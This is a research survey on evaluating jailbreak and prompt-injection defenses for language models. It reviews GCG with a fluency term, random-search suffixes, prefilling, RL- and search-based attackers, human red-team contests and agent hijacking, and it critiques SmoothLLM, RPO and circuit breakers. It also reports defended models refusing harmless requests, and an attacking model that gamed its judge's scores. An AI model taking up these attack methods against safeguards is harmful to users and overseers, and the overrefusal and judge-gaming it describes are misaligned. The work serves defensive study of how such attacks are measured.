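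Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, then asked how much of what researchers had learned from defending image classifiers applied to GCG. They took three kinds of defense from image research: detecting attacks, cleaning the input, and adversarial training. They followed two of the checklist's main recommendations by looking for adaptive attacks on most of the defenses and measuring how much each defense harmed ordinary use. But they changed the threat model in two ways.

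Jain's group replaced the perturbation budget with a limit on computation, counted in model evaluations. Nobody inspects prompts by eye, so an attacker gains little by keeping a change small. Computation matters more because GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much as attacks on images do. The group gave its attacks the same budget as in the original GCG paper, 513,000 evaluations over two models.

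They also treated white-box robustness as an aspiration and recommended aiming for gray-box robustness, where the attacker can't see key parts of the system, such as the weights of the model or of a detector. They pointed out that ChatGPT's weights are secret, and that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training by training it further, without a jailbreak. They added that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also depend largely on secret models. This departs from the 2019 checklist, because a detector's weights may be hard to replace after a leak and attackers may be able to extract them through queries.

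Their evidence for the cost argument came mainly from a filter that rejects text with high perplexity. GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so the filter caught almost all of them. For the adaptive attack, Jain and colleagues added fluency to GCG's objective:

loss = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

L_target is low when the model is likely to begin with the desired answer, L_perplexity is low when the suffix is fluent, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.1, the attack nearly always passed a filter that checked the whole prompt. Only about 20% of the prompts passed a stricter filter that checked them in short windows, and a larger α made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that passed the stricter filter from 17% to 32%. The filter also wrongly blocked about one in ten harmless prompts, which the researchers considered too many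 for a filter used alone.

Another defense had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before it reached the model. GCG's success rate on the model Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. Jain's group then showed that an attacker with white-box access to a paraphraser could get around this defense. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, they found an input for which it output the exact ten tokens of an attack. They gave only one example, so they did not show how often the attack works.

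Jain and colleagues concluded that simple filters deserved more study for text than for images because existing optimizers struggled to satisfy two goals at once. They acknowledged that better optimizers might soon change this. They also asked whether anyone could prove that breaking a defense requires some minimum amount of computation, a kind of result described as potentially interesting in the revised checklist.

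The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that one optimizer did badly with one combined loss. The 2020 study had found the same fault in the original test of an image defense. Boreiko's group later adapted a different attack to stay within a perplexity limit, and it succeeded almost as often. The group's limit was looser and used a simpler measure of perplexity, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the filter did well in 2023 in large part because the attack was weak.

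### 2024: fitting the attack to the model

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, explicitly offered their recommendations as a counterpart to the 2019 and 2020 documents. They took their definition of an adaptive attack from the 2020 study but applied it to models rather than to defenses added to them, so the attack had to defeat the model's safety training. They adapted the attack to each model but kept it the same across requests.

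They surrounded each request with a hand-written template and used random search to improve a 25-token suffix, over up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts. On some models, they started the search with a suffix that had worked on an easier request. Where a service let users write the beginning of the model's answer (prefilling), they used that instead of a search. They tested 50 requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, as the judge, gave the answer the highest score.

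| Model | Attack that did badly | Attack fitted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Template alone, 0%; with random search, 50% | Search started from an earlier suffix, 100% |
| R2D2 | Standard template, search and earlier suffix, 12% | Different template containing an example, with search, 100% |
| GPT-4o | Standard template, 0% | Custom template, search and earlier suffix, 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Suffix transferred from GPT-4, 0% | Prefilling, 100% |

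The attack that beat Llama 2 had a success rate of 12% on R2D2, so an evaluator who used only that attack would probably have called R2D2 robust. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by a suffix, so the three researchers changed the structure of the prompt. The new template worked less well than the old one on Llama 2. Since no single method worked well on every model, they advise evaluators to combine several and look for each model's weaknesses. They also warn that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks, such as the one in HarmBench, can greatly overestimate robustness.

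Andriushchenko and colleagues also kept the advice on convergence and publication. They plotted success against the number of search steps and released their code, logs and successful prompts. They didn't measure usefulness on harmless requests, since they weren't proposing a defense.

Some of their results depend on what the service allows. The 100% result for Claude 3 Opus applies only to a service that allows prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A threat model like the one Boreiko's group used would exclude this. Claude 2.1 was harder to break and took up to 100 restarts, and GPT-4 wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's answers as successes.

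In the same month, the three researchers joined Tramèr and others to publish a benchmark. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) turned several items of advice into shared software. It provided 100 harmful requests, standard settings for running models, five ready-made defenses, a public leaderboard, and an archive of successful prompts with the number of queries each had taken. Within two months, other researchers, including the Gemini 1.5 team at Google, were using parts of it.

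JailbreakBench standardizes defenses but not attacks, because a good attack has to differ from one defense to the next. Chao and colleagues also keep the checklist's warning about weak attacks, noting that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the best attack's success rate.

They added two things that image researchers hadn't needed. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which exposes a defense that refuses anything containing an alarming word. They also tested the automated judges that decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. Three experts labelled 200 jailbreak attempts, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the researchers added 100 harmless examples from XSTest. A judge that looked for fixed phrases matched the experts' majority label only 56% of the time. The best judge, Llama 3 70B with a suitable prompt, matched it 91%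 of the time but counted about 12% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. If it did the same in a real evaluation, an attack that always failed would appear to succeed on about one request in eight.

Query counts can also be misleading. For a Llama 2 model protected by a perplexity filter, the leaderboard listed an average of 25 queries for the random-search attack and 12.8 million for GCG. But the random-search attack reused suffixes from earlier searches, and the 25 queries presumably don't include those searches.

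The archive could encourage static testing. Chao's group suggests that developers use it as training data for defenses, which may be useful. But a developer who trained a model on the archived prompts and then tested it on the same prompts would repeat a mistake the 2019 checklist warns about.

### 2025: two governments give advice

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US AI Safety Institute in January 2025, reports tests on AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that summer, and the post now appears under the new name. The post covers prompt injections that make an agent carry out an attacker's task, which CAISI calls hijacking.

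The institute's staff tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, travel services and banks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Together with testers from the UK's AI Security Institute, they then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some of the user's tasks and measured success on others. The 2019 checklist has no rule requiring this split, because someone attacking an image classifier can fit the attack to each image. Someone who plants instructions in an email usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do, so testing on new tasks is more realistic. The attacks also worked in three environments the team hadn't designed them for.

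CAISI recommends repeating each attack. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. Because it reached only 80%, the attacks must have failed nearly every time in some cases, so success rates varied widely around the average. CAISI advises reporting each malicious task separately, both for this reason and because the tasks' consequences differ so much. Sending a harmless email to a stranger is less serious than running a malicious program or stealing a user's files.

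The post keeps the checklist's advice on adaptive attacks and sharing code, and CAISI released its corrections and additions to AgentDojo. The post doesn't recommend measuring how well a protected agent does its ordinary work, or explain how to tell when an attack has run long enough.

Britain's guidance followed on February 4, 2025, according to UK AISI, the AI Security Institute that had helped with the American tests. It is for companies that release advanced models, and it concerns safeguards against misuse. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

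1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the service and those that keep the protection working over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

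The first step matches the checklist's requirement for a precise threat model. The fourth makes the developer responsible for later tests, which Carlini and his co-authors had mostly hoped other researchers would do. The institute also released a template of questions with the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. In May it added a worked example in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

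UK AISI is less strict than the checklist in two respects. First, it accepts static tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, alongside attacks by expert testers and automated attacks, although a company would still have to argue that its evidence as a whole was sufficient. Second, it accepts that some details are commercially sensitive. The checklist asks for the code and the model, whereas UK AISI suggests that outside experts review the company's justification and that the company publish it, redacted if necessary.

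### October 2025: twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, a group that included Carlini, Tramèr and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the fullest restatement. They attacked twelve published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

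They argue that researchers drew the wrong lesson from images. In most of computer security, the best attacks come from people, who use software to help them. Image classifiers were an exception, because algorithms such as PGD needed little computation and found adversarial examples far better than any person could. Researchers then expected automated attacks to work equally well on language models. These attacks were slow, needed a lot of computation and were often less effective than attacks by skilled people, so researchers tested defenses with fixed collections of prompts or with generic attacks on small budgets.

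Nasr's group calls this situation "strictly worse" than adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. They cite papers that used static tests or unadapted attacks, but they don't count how many did so in either period. By the 2020 study's estimate, almost no image defenses faced adaptive attacks in 2017, so the share can hardly be lower for language models. The comparison makes more sense as a claim about attack tools, because image researchers who ran a standard attack without adapting it at least had one that worked well on undefended models.

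#### How the attacks work

The group's three levels of access determine what an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. An attacker who sees gradients or word probabilities can tell whether the model came closer to the answer she wanted. If she sees only the finished text, she has to judge progress from its wording.

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes inputs, scores them by running them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next ones. The group thinks a defense isn't robust if any adaptive version of this loop defeats it.

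The group relied least on gradient attacks, and ran GCG on only one defense.

The group attacked four defenses by using reinforcement learning to train a second language model as the attacker. In each session, this model generates an input, receives the defended system's answer and a score, and then generates another, for five rounds. It runs 32 sessions per target, producing up to 160 inputs, and training then makes high-scoring inputs more likely.

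Search attacks leave the attacking model unchanged but show it earlier attempts and their results. Gemini 2.5 Pro used these to write eight new inputs at a time. Another language model rated each result from 1 to 10 to show which failed attempts had come close. The program kept the best inputs of different lengths and kinds, so that the search didn't narrow to one idea too early. The attack could make up to 800 queries but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The group used it on the other eight defenses.

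In the last kind of attack, people did the proposing and selecting themselves.

This design partly counters the 2020 study's claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The reinforcement learning attacker received the section of each paper that explained how the defense worked, and it adjusted its inputs based on the defense's responses. But people still chose which attack to use and wrote a separate scoring rule for each defense tested with reinforcement learning, so much of the adaptation remained manual.

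#### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. In each, the agent had a task, and the participant had to make the agent carry out a malicious task. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which encouraged people to keep looking for shorter attacks. Software checked the results, and human judges handled appeals.

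The group could compare people with the search attack in 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

These figures compare a crowd with a single run of the search. Several hundred people may have tried a scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search's results considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. The contest is good evidence that evaluators should include people, but it doesn't show that a typical skilled person beats an automated search.

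The participants also knew less than an attacker should under the 2019 rules, because they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Their success is therefore stronger evidence that the defenses are weak, and people who knew these details might have needed fewer attempts.

#### Four lessons

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons:

- Small static tests mislead. Defenses that report almost no successful attacks on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.
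- Automated attacks are useful but not sufficient. A defense that fails against one isn't robust, but surviving one doesn't establish that it is, and designers shouldn't build defenses to beat a particular attack.
- People still find attacks that software misses. Designers should spend time trying to break their own defense by hand and make it easy for others to try. Companies should tell their human testers how the defense works.
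- Judge models can be wrong, and an automated attack may learn to exploit their mistakes.

The group saw the last problem in its own experiments. One defense was supposed to stop an attacker from making the model print a chosen phrase. The attacking model started repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to repeat it too. This earned a high score but showed nothing about the defense, so the score was what the 2020 study calls an inconsistent loss. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

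The advice about human attackers is the largest addition to the 2019 checklist, which is almost entirely about algorithms. Nasr's group kept the rule that the attacker knows the defense, the demand for adaptive attacks, and the objection to limits on computing time. The group also measured how well agents did their ordinary work with defenses in place and found that filters often made them much less useful, but it didn't include this among its lessons.

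#### What the twelve breaks leave open

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. That is the right way to test whether a defense can be broken, but it doesn't show which attack is best in general. They also used the benchmarks from the original papers where they could, so if attacks succeed 95% of the time against one defense and 80% against another, the second isn't necessarily stronger.

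Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any outside data. In most of the scenarios they chose, an attack on such a defense is certain to fail, because the planted instructions arrive after the agent has made its plan. They say that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful, and that testing them properly would require different scenarios. Their results therefore don't show that every known approach to prompt injection fails.

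The large computing budgets also leave open Jain's question of whether a defense that eventually breaks might still make attacks take too much computation to be practical. The study's query counts give a partial answer. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 queries with no defense and between 14 and 46 with one, so these defenses added few queries to them.

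### 2026: a larger contest and a request for advice

About a year after its first post, CAISI published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a report on another contest, run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but that is hard to avoid over an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, so the number of successful attacks is more informative. That number differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always more robust.

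The contest also adds to the advice on transfer attacks. The 2019 checklist recommends developing them on a model as similar as possible to the defended one. CAISI reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. An evaluator who can't attack the target directly may therefore do better with attacks that have beaten a robust model. If attacks developed on a weaker model fail against the target, that is only weak evidence that the target is robust.

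Official advice was still incomplete on January 8, when CAISI (2026) published a request for information about how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. CAISI asked people who build and use agents for examples, case studies and recommendations, according to MeriTalk.

### The 2019 items in the later documents

Every document keeps some form of adaptive testing, but most of the checklist's sanity checks are missing. A dash in the table means an item isn't among a document's main recommendations or methods. The UK column follows the institute's summary of its principles.

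| 2019 item | Jain and colleagues, 2023 | Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024 | Chao and colleagues, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 | UK AISI, 2025 | Nasr and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a threat model | Limits computation instead of wording | States the access to each model | Accepts many kinds and labels them | Attacker plants text in outside data | Name the attackers and assumptions | Three levels of access |
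| Assume the attacker knows the defense | Only as an aspiration | Uses what is known about each model | – | – | – | Yes, but contest participants didn't know |
| Attack adaptively | On most defenses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expert attacks, with static tests also accepted | Yes, including attacks by people |
| Show success against budget | One fixed budget | Plots search steps | Records queries | Compares 1 and 25 attempts | – | Plots queries |
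| Check convergence | – | Plots progress and uses restarts | – | – | – | Notes when the search stops improving |
| Run sanity checks | – | Inspects answers by hand | Tests the judges | – | – | Checks successes by hand |
| Report performance without an attack | Yes | – | 100 harmless requests | – | – | Measured, but not one of the lessons |
| Release code and models | – | Code, logs and prompts | Code and prompts | Improved test software | Justification, redacted if necessary | Urges designers to release defenses that are easy to test |

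## Did papers on jailbreak defenses follow the advice?

Designers of several well-known jailbreak defenses published them in 2023 and 2024, four or five years after the checklist for image classifiers. Six questions show how far they followed it:

1. Does the paper state a threat model in which the attacker knows the defense?
2. Did the designers build an attack for this particular defense?
3. Did they run the attack until it stopped improving?
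4. Did they include a sanity check?
5. Did they report the cost to ordinary use?
6. What did other researchers find when they tested the defense later?

A paper can get a "yes" on the second question with a weak attack, as most of the thirteen image papers did. The third and fourth questions help readers judge whether the attack was strong.

### Self-reminders

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the simplest defenses, which adds a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to answer responsibly. Nasr and colleagues cite the paper among those that reused known jailbreak prompts, and among those whose automated attacks were typically not designed for the defense. Jailbreaks written before a reminder existed can't show what an attacker would do after learning about it. Nasr and colleagues note that when developers first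 protected models with short instructions, attackers soon learned to write counter-instructions.

The results also depended on how Xie's group counted successes. In the *Supplementary Information* to an earlier version, they explain that checking tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers by hand would have been laborious. Any automatic method needs checking too, as the tests of judges for JailbreakBench showed.

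### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits a weakness in GCG, the gradient attack that adds a suffix to a forbidden request. The suffix usually stops working if a few of its characters change. The defense makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and runs each one through the model. A judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the defense returns an answer from the larger group.

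Suppose a randomly changed copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability a. With N copies, the defense works with probability

Σ from t = N/2 to N of C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N − t)

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and a = 0.8, the attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. But the vote helps the attacker once she finds a prompt that usually survives the changes. If a = 0.2, the attack succeeds about 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a single changed copy. Robey's group calculates a by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least a set number of characters in its suffix change. The guarantee therefore covers suffixes that fail in this way, but not an attacker who looks for prompts that survive the changes.

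Robey and colleagues list resistance to adaptive attacks among the properties a defense should have, cite the 2020 study, and call adaptive attacks the "gold standard". GCG can't compute a gradient through SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote, so they built a substitute that averages over random changes to tokens instead. They optimized suffixes against the substitute and then tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than suffixes made for an undefended model, and the team concluded that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks.

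The 2019 checklist suggests instead that an adaptive attack that does no better than a generic one has probably been adapted badly. The designers also used an approximation for both the gradient and the output, which Athalye's group had found in 2018 to weaken attacks. GCG tries a batch of candidate suffixes at every step, so the designers could have scored each candidate on randomly changed copies of the real prompt.

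The SmoothLLM paper already included a stronger attack than GCG, called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR produces ordinary sentences that remain readable with a few wrong characters. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, but it only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR hadn't been adapted to the defense, so an obvious next test was a version that selected rewordings that still worked after the defense's character changes.

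Other parts of the evaluation follow the advice well. Robey's group showed that GCG worked on the undefended models, with success rates of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. They plotted the success of ordinary GCG against its number of steps. They also found that heavier changes to the prompt sometimes raised the attack success rate when the defense used few copies of the prompt, which shouldn't happen if the changes disrupt attacks. They traced this to the judge, which counted replies that the input was meaningless as jailbreaks.

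They also reported that the defense made the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The defense also has to run the model once for every copy. A rival paper, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), argues that character changes can alter a prompt so much that the model can no longer interpret a harmless question.

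To reduce this drawback, Robey and colleagues describe a variant that returns the model's answer to the original prompt unless every changed copy produces a harmful answer. They report that it is about as robust as the main version. Read literally, though, the rule would let GCG through. If the model refuses the changed copies, the variant returns its answer to the original prompt, where the suffix still works. The description probably omits or misstates a step, which other researchers can check in the released code.

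### Robust Prompt Optimization

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, turned GCG's method around. RPO searches for a 20-token suffix that makes the model refuse, and the developer places it after the user's message. The search includes an attacker:

choose the suffix s that minimizes L_safe(x* + s), where x* is the jailbreak that minimizes L_adv(x + s)

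Here x is a forbidden request. L_adv is low when the model is likely to comply, and L_safe is low when it is likely to refuse. Every 50 steps, the program picks whichever of three kinds of jailbreak works best against the current suffix, then improves the suffix's defense against that jailbreak. This resembles adversarial training, except that the model's weights don't change.

Zhou and colleagues define one of the broader threat models in this literature. Their attacker can try different jailbreaks until one works and can write anything that fits in the model's input, but can't alter the system prompt or the markers between speakers. The paper's main experiments use existing attacks. In a further experiment, the attacker has white-box access to the defense and can optimize GCG or PAIR with the defensive suffix in place.

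| Attack on RPO, 100 JailbreakBench requests | Vicuna | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, no defense | 82% | 4% |
| PAIR, main test | 16% | 0% |
| PAIR, adaptive | 20% | 0% |
| GCG, no defense | 58% | 2% |
| GCG, main test | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, adaptive | 1% | 0% |

We can learn very little from the Llama 2 results, because the attacks hardly worked on that model even without a defense. Andriushchenko's group reached a 100% attack success rate on the same model with random search, so a much stronger attack was possible. The Vicuna results are more informative, but the adaptive GCG attack ran for the default 500 steps, and the main text has no curve showing whether more steps would have helped.

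The comparison with other defenses is also uneven. The researchers say in the caption of the adaptive results that they designed an attack for each defense. In the text, they say they attacked the perplexity filter with a version of GCG made for it, but used generic attacks on SmoothLLM and paraphrasing, which they found hard to attack adaptively. SmoothLLM still let through 47% of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna and 25% on GPT-4.

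Another warning came from HarmBench, which includes attacks and kinds of requests that RPO hadn't been optimized for. On JailbreakBench, RPO lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. On HarmBench, it lowered that rate only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Zhou and colleagues report this openly and attribute it to the difficulty of generalizing to new attacks and requests. But PAIR was one of the attacks used to optimize the suffix, so new attacks can't explain this result.

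The paper also includes a theorem about unknown attacks. As printed, the formula guarantees a larger improvement when the unknown attack is more likely to be stronger than the one used in training. The accompanying text describes the reverse, which makes more sense, so the formula may have the wrong sign. Either way, the bound depends on how often a new attack would be stronger, which researchers can only find out by trying to build one.

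RPO had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna and from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4. Zhou's group says the suffix doesn't cause needless refusals, but the main text gives no refusal rate. The model sometimes mentions the suffix when it answers a short question, so they suggest adding it only to longer prompts, but an attacker who knew this rule could avoid the suffix by writing short prompts.

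Nasr and colleagues later attacked RPO on HarmBench, succeeding 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% with a gradient attack. Zhou's group had also tested RPO against a gradient attack, GCG, but its success rate was at most 1% on JailbreakBench, and on HarmBench it was 6.7% against Llama 2 and 9.3% against GPT-3.5. The set-ups may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the original attack was too weak. Nasr's group also found that the same kinds of attack worked with and without the defense.

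### Circuit breakers

The designers of circuit breakers wanted to avoid the contest between particular attacks and particular defenses. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that a model has to form some internal representation of harmful content before it can write it, whatever prompt caused it to do so. They therefore trained the model to disrupt these representations. In simplified form, the training loss is

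c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text

h is the list of internal values in the model being trained, and h₀ is the list that the original model produces for the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the internal values for harmful text away from their original direction, and the second keeps those for harmless text where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

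#### A broad test with few adapted attacks

Zou's group tested nine kinds of attack on HarmBench requests, a wider range than in either of the other two papers. The attacks included prefilling, translated requests, and two that change the model's internal values directly. They also checked the judge's decisions by hand. The average success rate across these attacks and a test with no attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B.

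Under the checklist's per-input rule, a request counts as broken if any attack breaks it. PAIR alone succeeded 23.3% of the time on the protected Mistral model, so the model's overall attack success rate would be at least 23.3%, and probably higher, instead of 9.8%.

The main text doesn't describe an attack designed for circuit breakers. The two attacks on internal values come closest. One weakens the model's internal directions associated with refusing, but circuit breakers are meant to work after an attacker has got past the refusal. The other, the embedding attack, makes the model more likely to begin with a phrase of agreement. A model with circuit breakers may begin that way and then produce nonsense, so this objective doesn't measure what the attacker wants.

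The results also show that the embedding attack failed a sanity check. With no limit on the changes it could make, it should have succeeded on nearly every request to an undefended model, but it succeeded on only 92.1% for Mistral and 80.4% for Llama 3. Its success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on the protected models were therefore weak evidence of their robustness.

Schwinn and Geisler, who raised both figures to 100%, drew on earlier image research, including the 2020 study. Following that study's advice, they used an unlimited attack as a sanity check, adjusted the attack's settings, and counted a request as broken if any of several answers was harmful. But their attack works only if the attacker can change the model's embeddings.

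The later reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues doesn't have that limitation, because it writes ordinary text. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. They class circuit breakers among the defenses that train against existing attacks, and say that such training doesn't generalize. That explanation fits poorly, since Zou's group trained on harmful answers with the requests removed so that the defense wouldn't depend on any attack. The result shows that the defense fails, but it's less clear why.

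Zou and colleagues also tried a variant that leaves the model unchanged and uses a small classifier, called a probe, to stop the answer when the model's internal values look harmful. The better version cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%. They state that their attacker didn't know about the probe and that this made the test weaker. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the probe would stop an attacker who knew about it. Many of the detector papers of 2017 left the same question open but disclosed it less clearly.

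#### How often does the protected model refuse harmless requests?

The circuit breakers paper reports changes of less than 1% on general ability tests. It also measures how often models refuse harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With circuit breakers, Llama 3's refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the research group Confirm Labs, reports a much larger increase in refusals, from 4% to 38.5%, on OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but sound suspicious. A reader asked in the comments on the LessWrong copy why the two tests gave such different results. The post's author then tried about 200 WildChat prompts and got numbers similar to those of Zou's group, so both measurements seem correct.

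WildChat shows roughly what ordinary users would notice, while OR-Bench focuses on prompts near the border between acceptable and unacceptable. The author argued that the protected model had begun to react to single words. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who was struggling to breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Another commenter replied that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also refused harmful requests that contained no alarming words, including some in French.

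A model can resist more attacks by refusing more of everything that looks suspicious, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may come from a stricter threshold for refusal. The 2019 checklist includes an ROC curve for this reason. Neither refusal rate shows how robust an ordinary model would be if its developer made it equally cautious.

The post also reports that the model became easier to attack when the attack aimed for a different opening phrase. One commenter objected that the author had picked the phrase using a single request and then tested it on the same request. The author answered that it was only the fourth phrase tried, and another reader argued that one case is enough because robustness concerns the worst case. One success proves that the model is vulnerable on that request, but the first commenter wanted to know how often the attack works and how much effort it takes, which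 one success doesn't show.

### Do attacks over several messages count?

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B in conversation. The testers had only a chat window, so they couldn't read the model's probabilities, edit its earlier answers or write the beginning of its next one, but they could send any number of messages within 30 minutes. Up to two people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An answer counted as a success only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both accepted it.

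The researchers also ran six automated attacks with their default settings. For three of the defenses, they counted the defense as broken on a request if any of the six attacks succeeded. They couldn't run these attacks on Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with other methods, so its figure comes from Zou's paper.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People, over several messages |
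|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training (trains against changes to the model's internal values) | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa (trains the model's answers) | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% in Zou's tests, except 7.9% for embeddings | – | 70.4% |

Cygnet appeared safer than circuit breakers alone under automated attacks, but people broke it more often. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

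Li and colleagues argue that testing one message at a time is an insufficient threat model, because real users hold conversations. Zou's group had limited its claim, stating in the conclusion that the paper focuses on single-turn conversations, with one message and one answer. Under the 2019 checklist, attackers must stay within the threat model that the designers state, so the 51.7% result over several messages doesn't break that claim.

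In the abstract, however, Zou's group makes the broader claim that the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". The group also presents it as a step towards reliable safeguards, without mentioning the limit to one message. A developer who read only the abstract would expect the method to protect a chat service, and Li's results are a fair test of that expectation. Li's attackers also had much less access than Zou's white-box attackers. Li's study is best read as refuting the broad claim but not the narrow one about single messages. Nasr's group later refuted the narrow claim too, if its attack used single prompts, as its published examples suggest.

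The study can't show how much the extra messages helped, because the human and automated attacks also differed in who wrote them and how far they adapted to the model's answers. None of the automated attacks was tailored to a defense. A group of human testers limited to a single message would have separated these effects. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets of figures.

They also tested the defenses without the extra filters a company might well add. Research presented in 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference, found that evaluators have to attack such a pipeline of safeguards as a whole.

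Li's group also tested unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. Human testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biology questions, while the six automated attacks together recovered 25.6%. The testers had no expertise in biosecurity and found the task harder than the HarmBench requests, so specialists might have recovered more.

### The answers side by side

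The table covers the three papers with the most detailed evaluations.

| Question | SmoothLLM | RPO | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker know the defense? | Yes, in one experiment | Yes, in one experiment | White-box access in some attacks, but no knowledge of the probe |
| Did the designers build an attack for it? | Yes, but against a substitute | Yes, GCG and PAIR with the suffix in place | General attacks only, in the main text |
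| Did the attack converge? | Curve for ordinary GCG | No curve in the main text | No curve in the main text |
| Is there a sanity check? | Tested GCG without the defense and explained an odd result | Tested attacks without the defense, but they barely worked on Llama 2 | Tested attacks without the defense, but the unlimited one fell short of 100% |
| Is the cost to ordinary use reported? | Four tests and the extra queries | Two ability tests, no refusal rate in the main text | Ability tests and needless refusals |
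| What did later tests find? | 47% for unadapted PAIR on Vicuna | 98% and 96% | 100% with altered embeddings and 100% with text |

All three groups measured how much their defenses impaired ordinary use and tested attacks on undefended models. Two built an adaptive attack, and none relied only on a fixed list of old prompts. These papers therefore did more than Nasr's criticism of static tests would suggest.

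Their adaptive attacks failed for much the same reasons as those in the thirteen image papers. Robey's group attacked an approximation of its defense, and Zhou's group used a standard attack at its standard length. In each paper, some result should have prompted more work, most clearly that PAIR did better than GCG against all three defenses. PAIR kept about half its success rate against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, reached 20% against RPO on the same model compared with GCG's 1%, and reached 23.3% against circuit breakers on Mistral compared with GCG's 11.2%. None of the designers reports developing PAIR much further.

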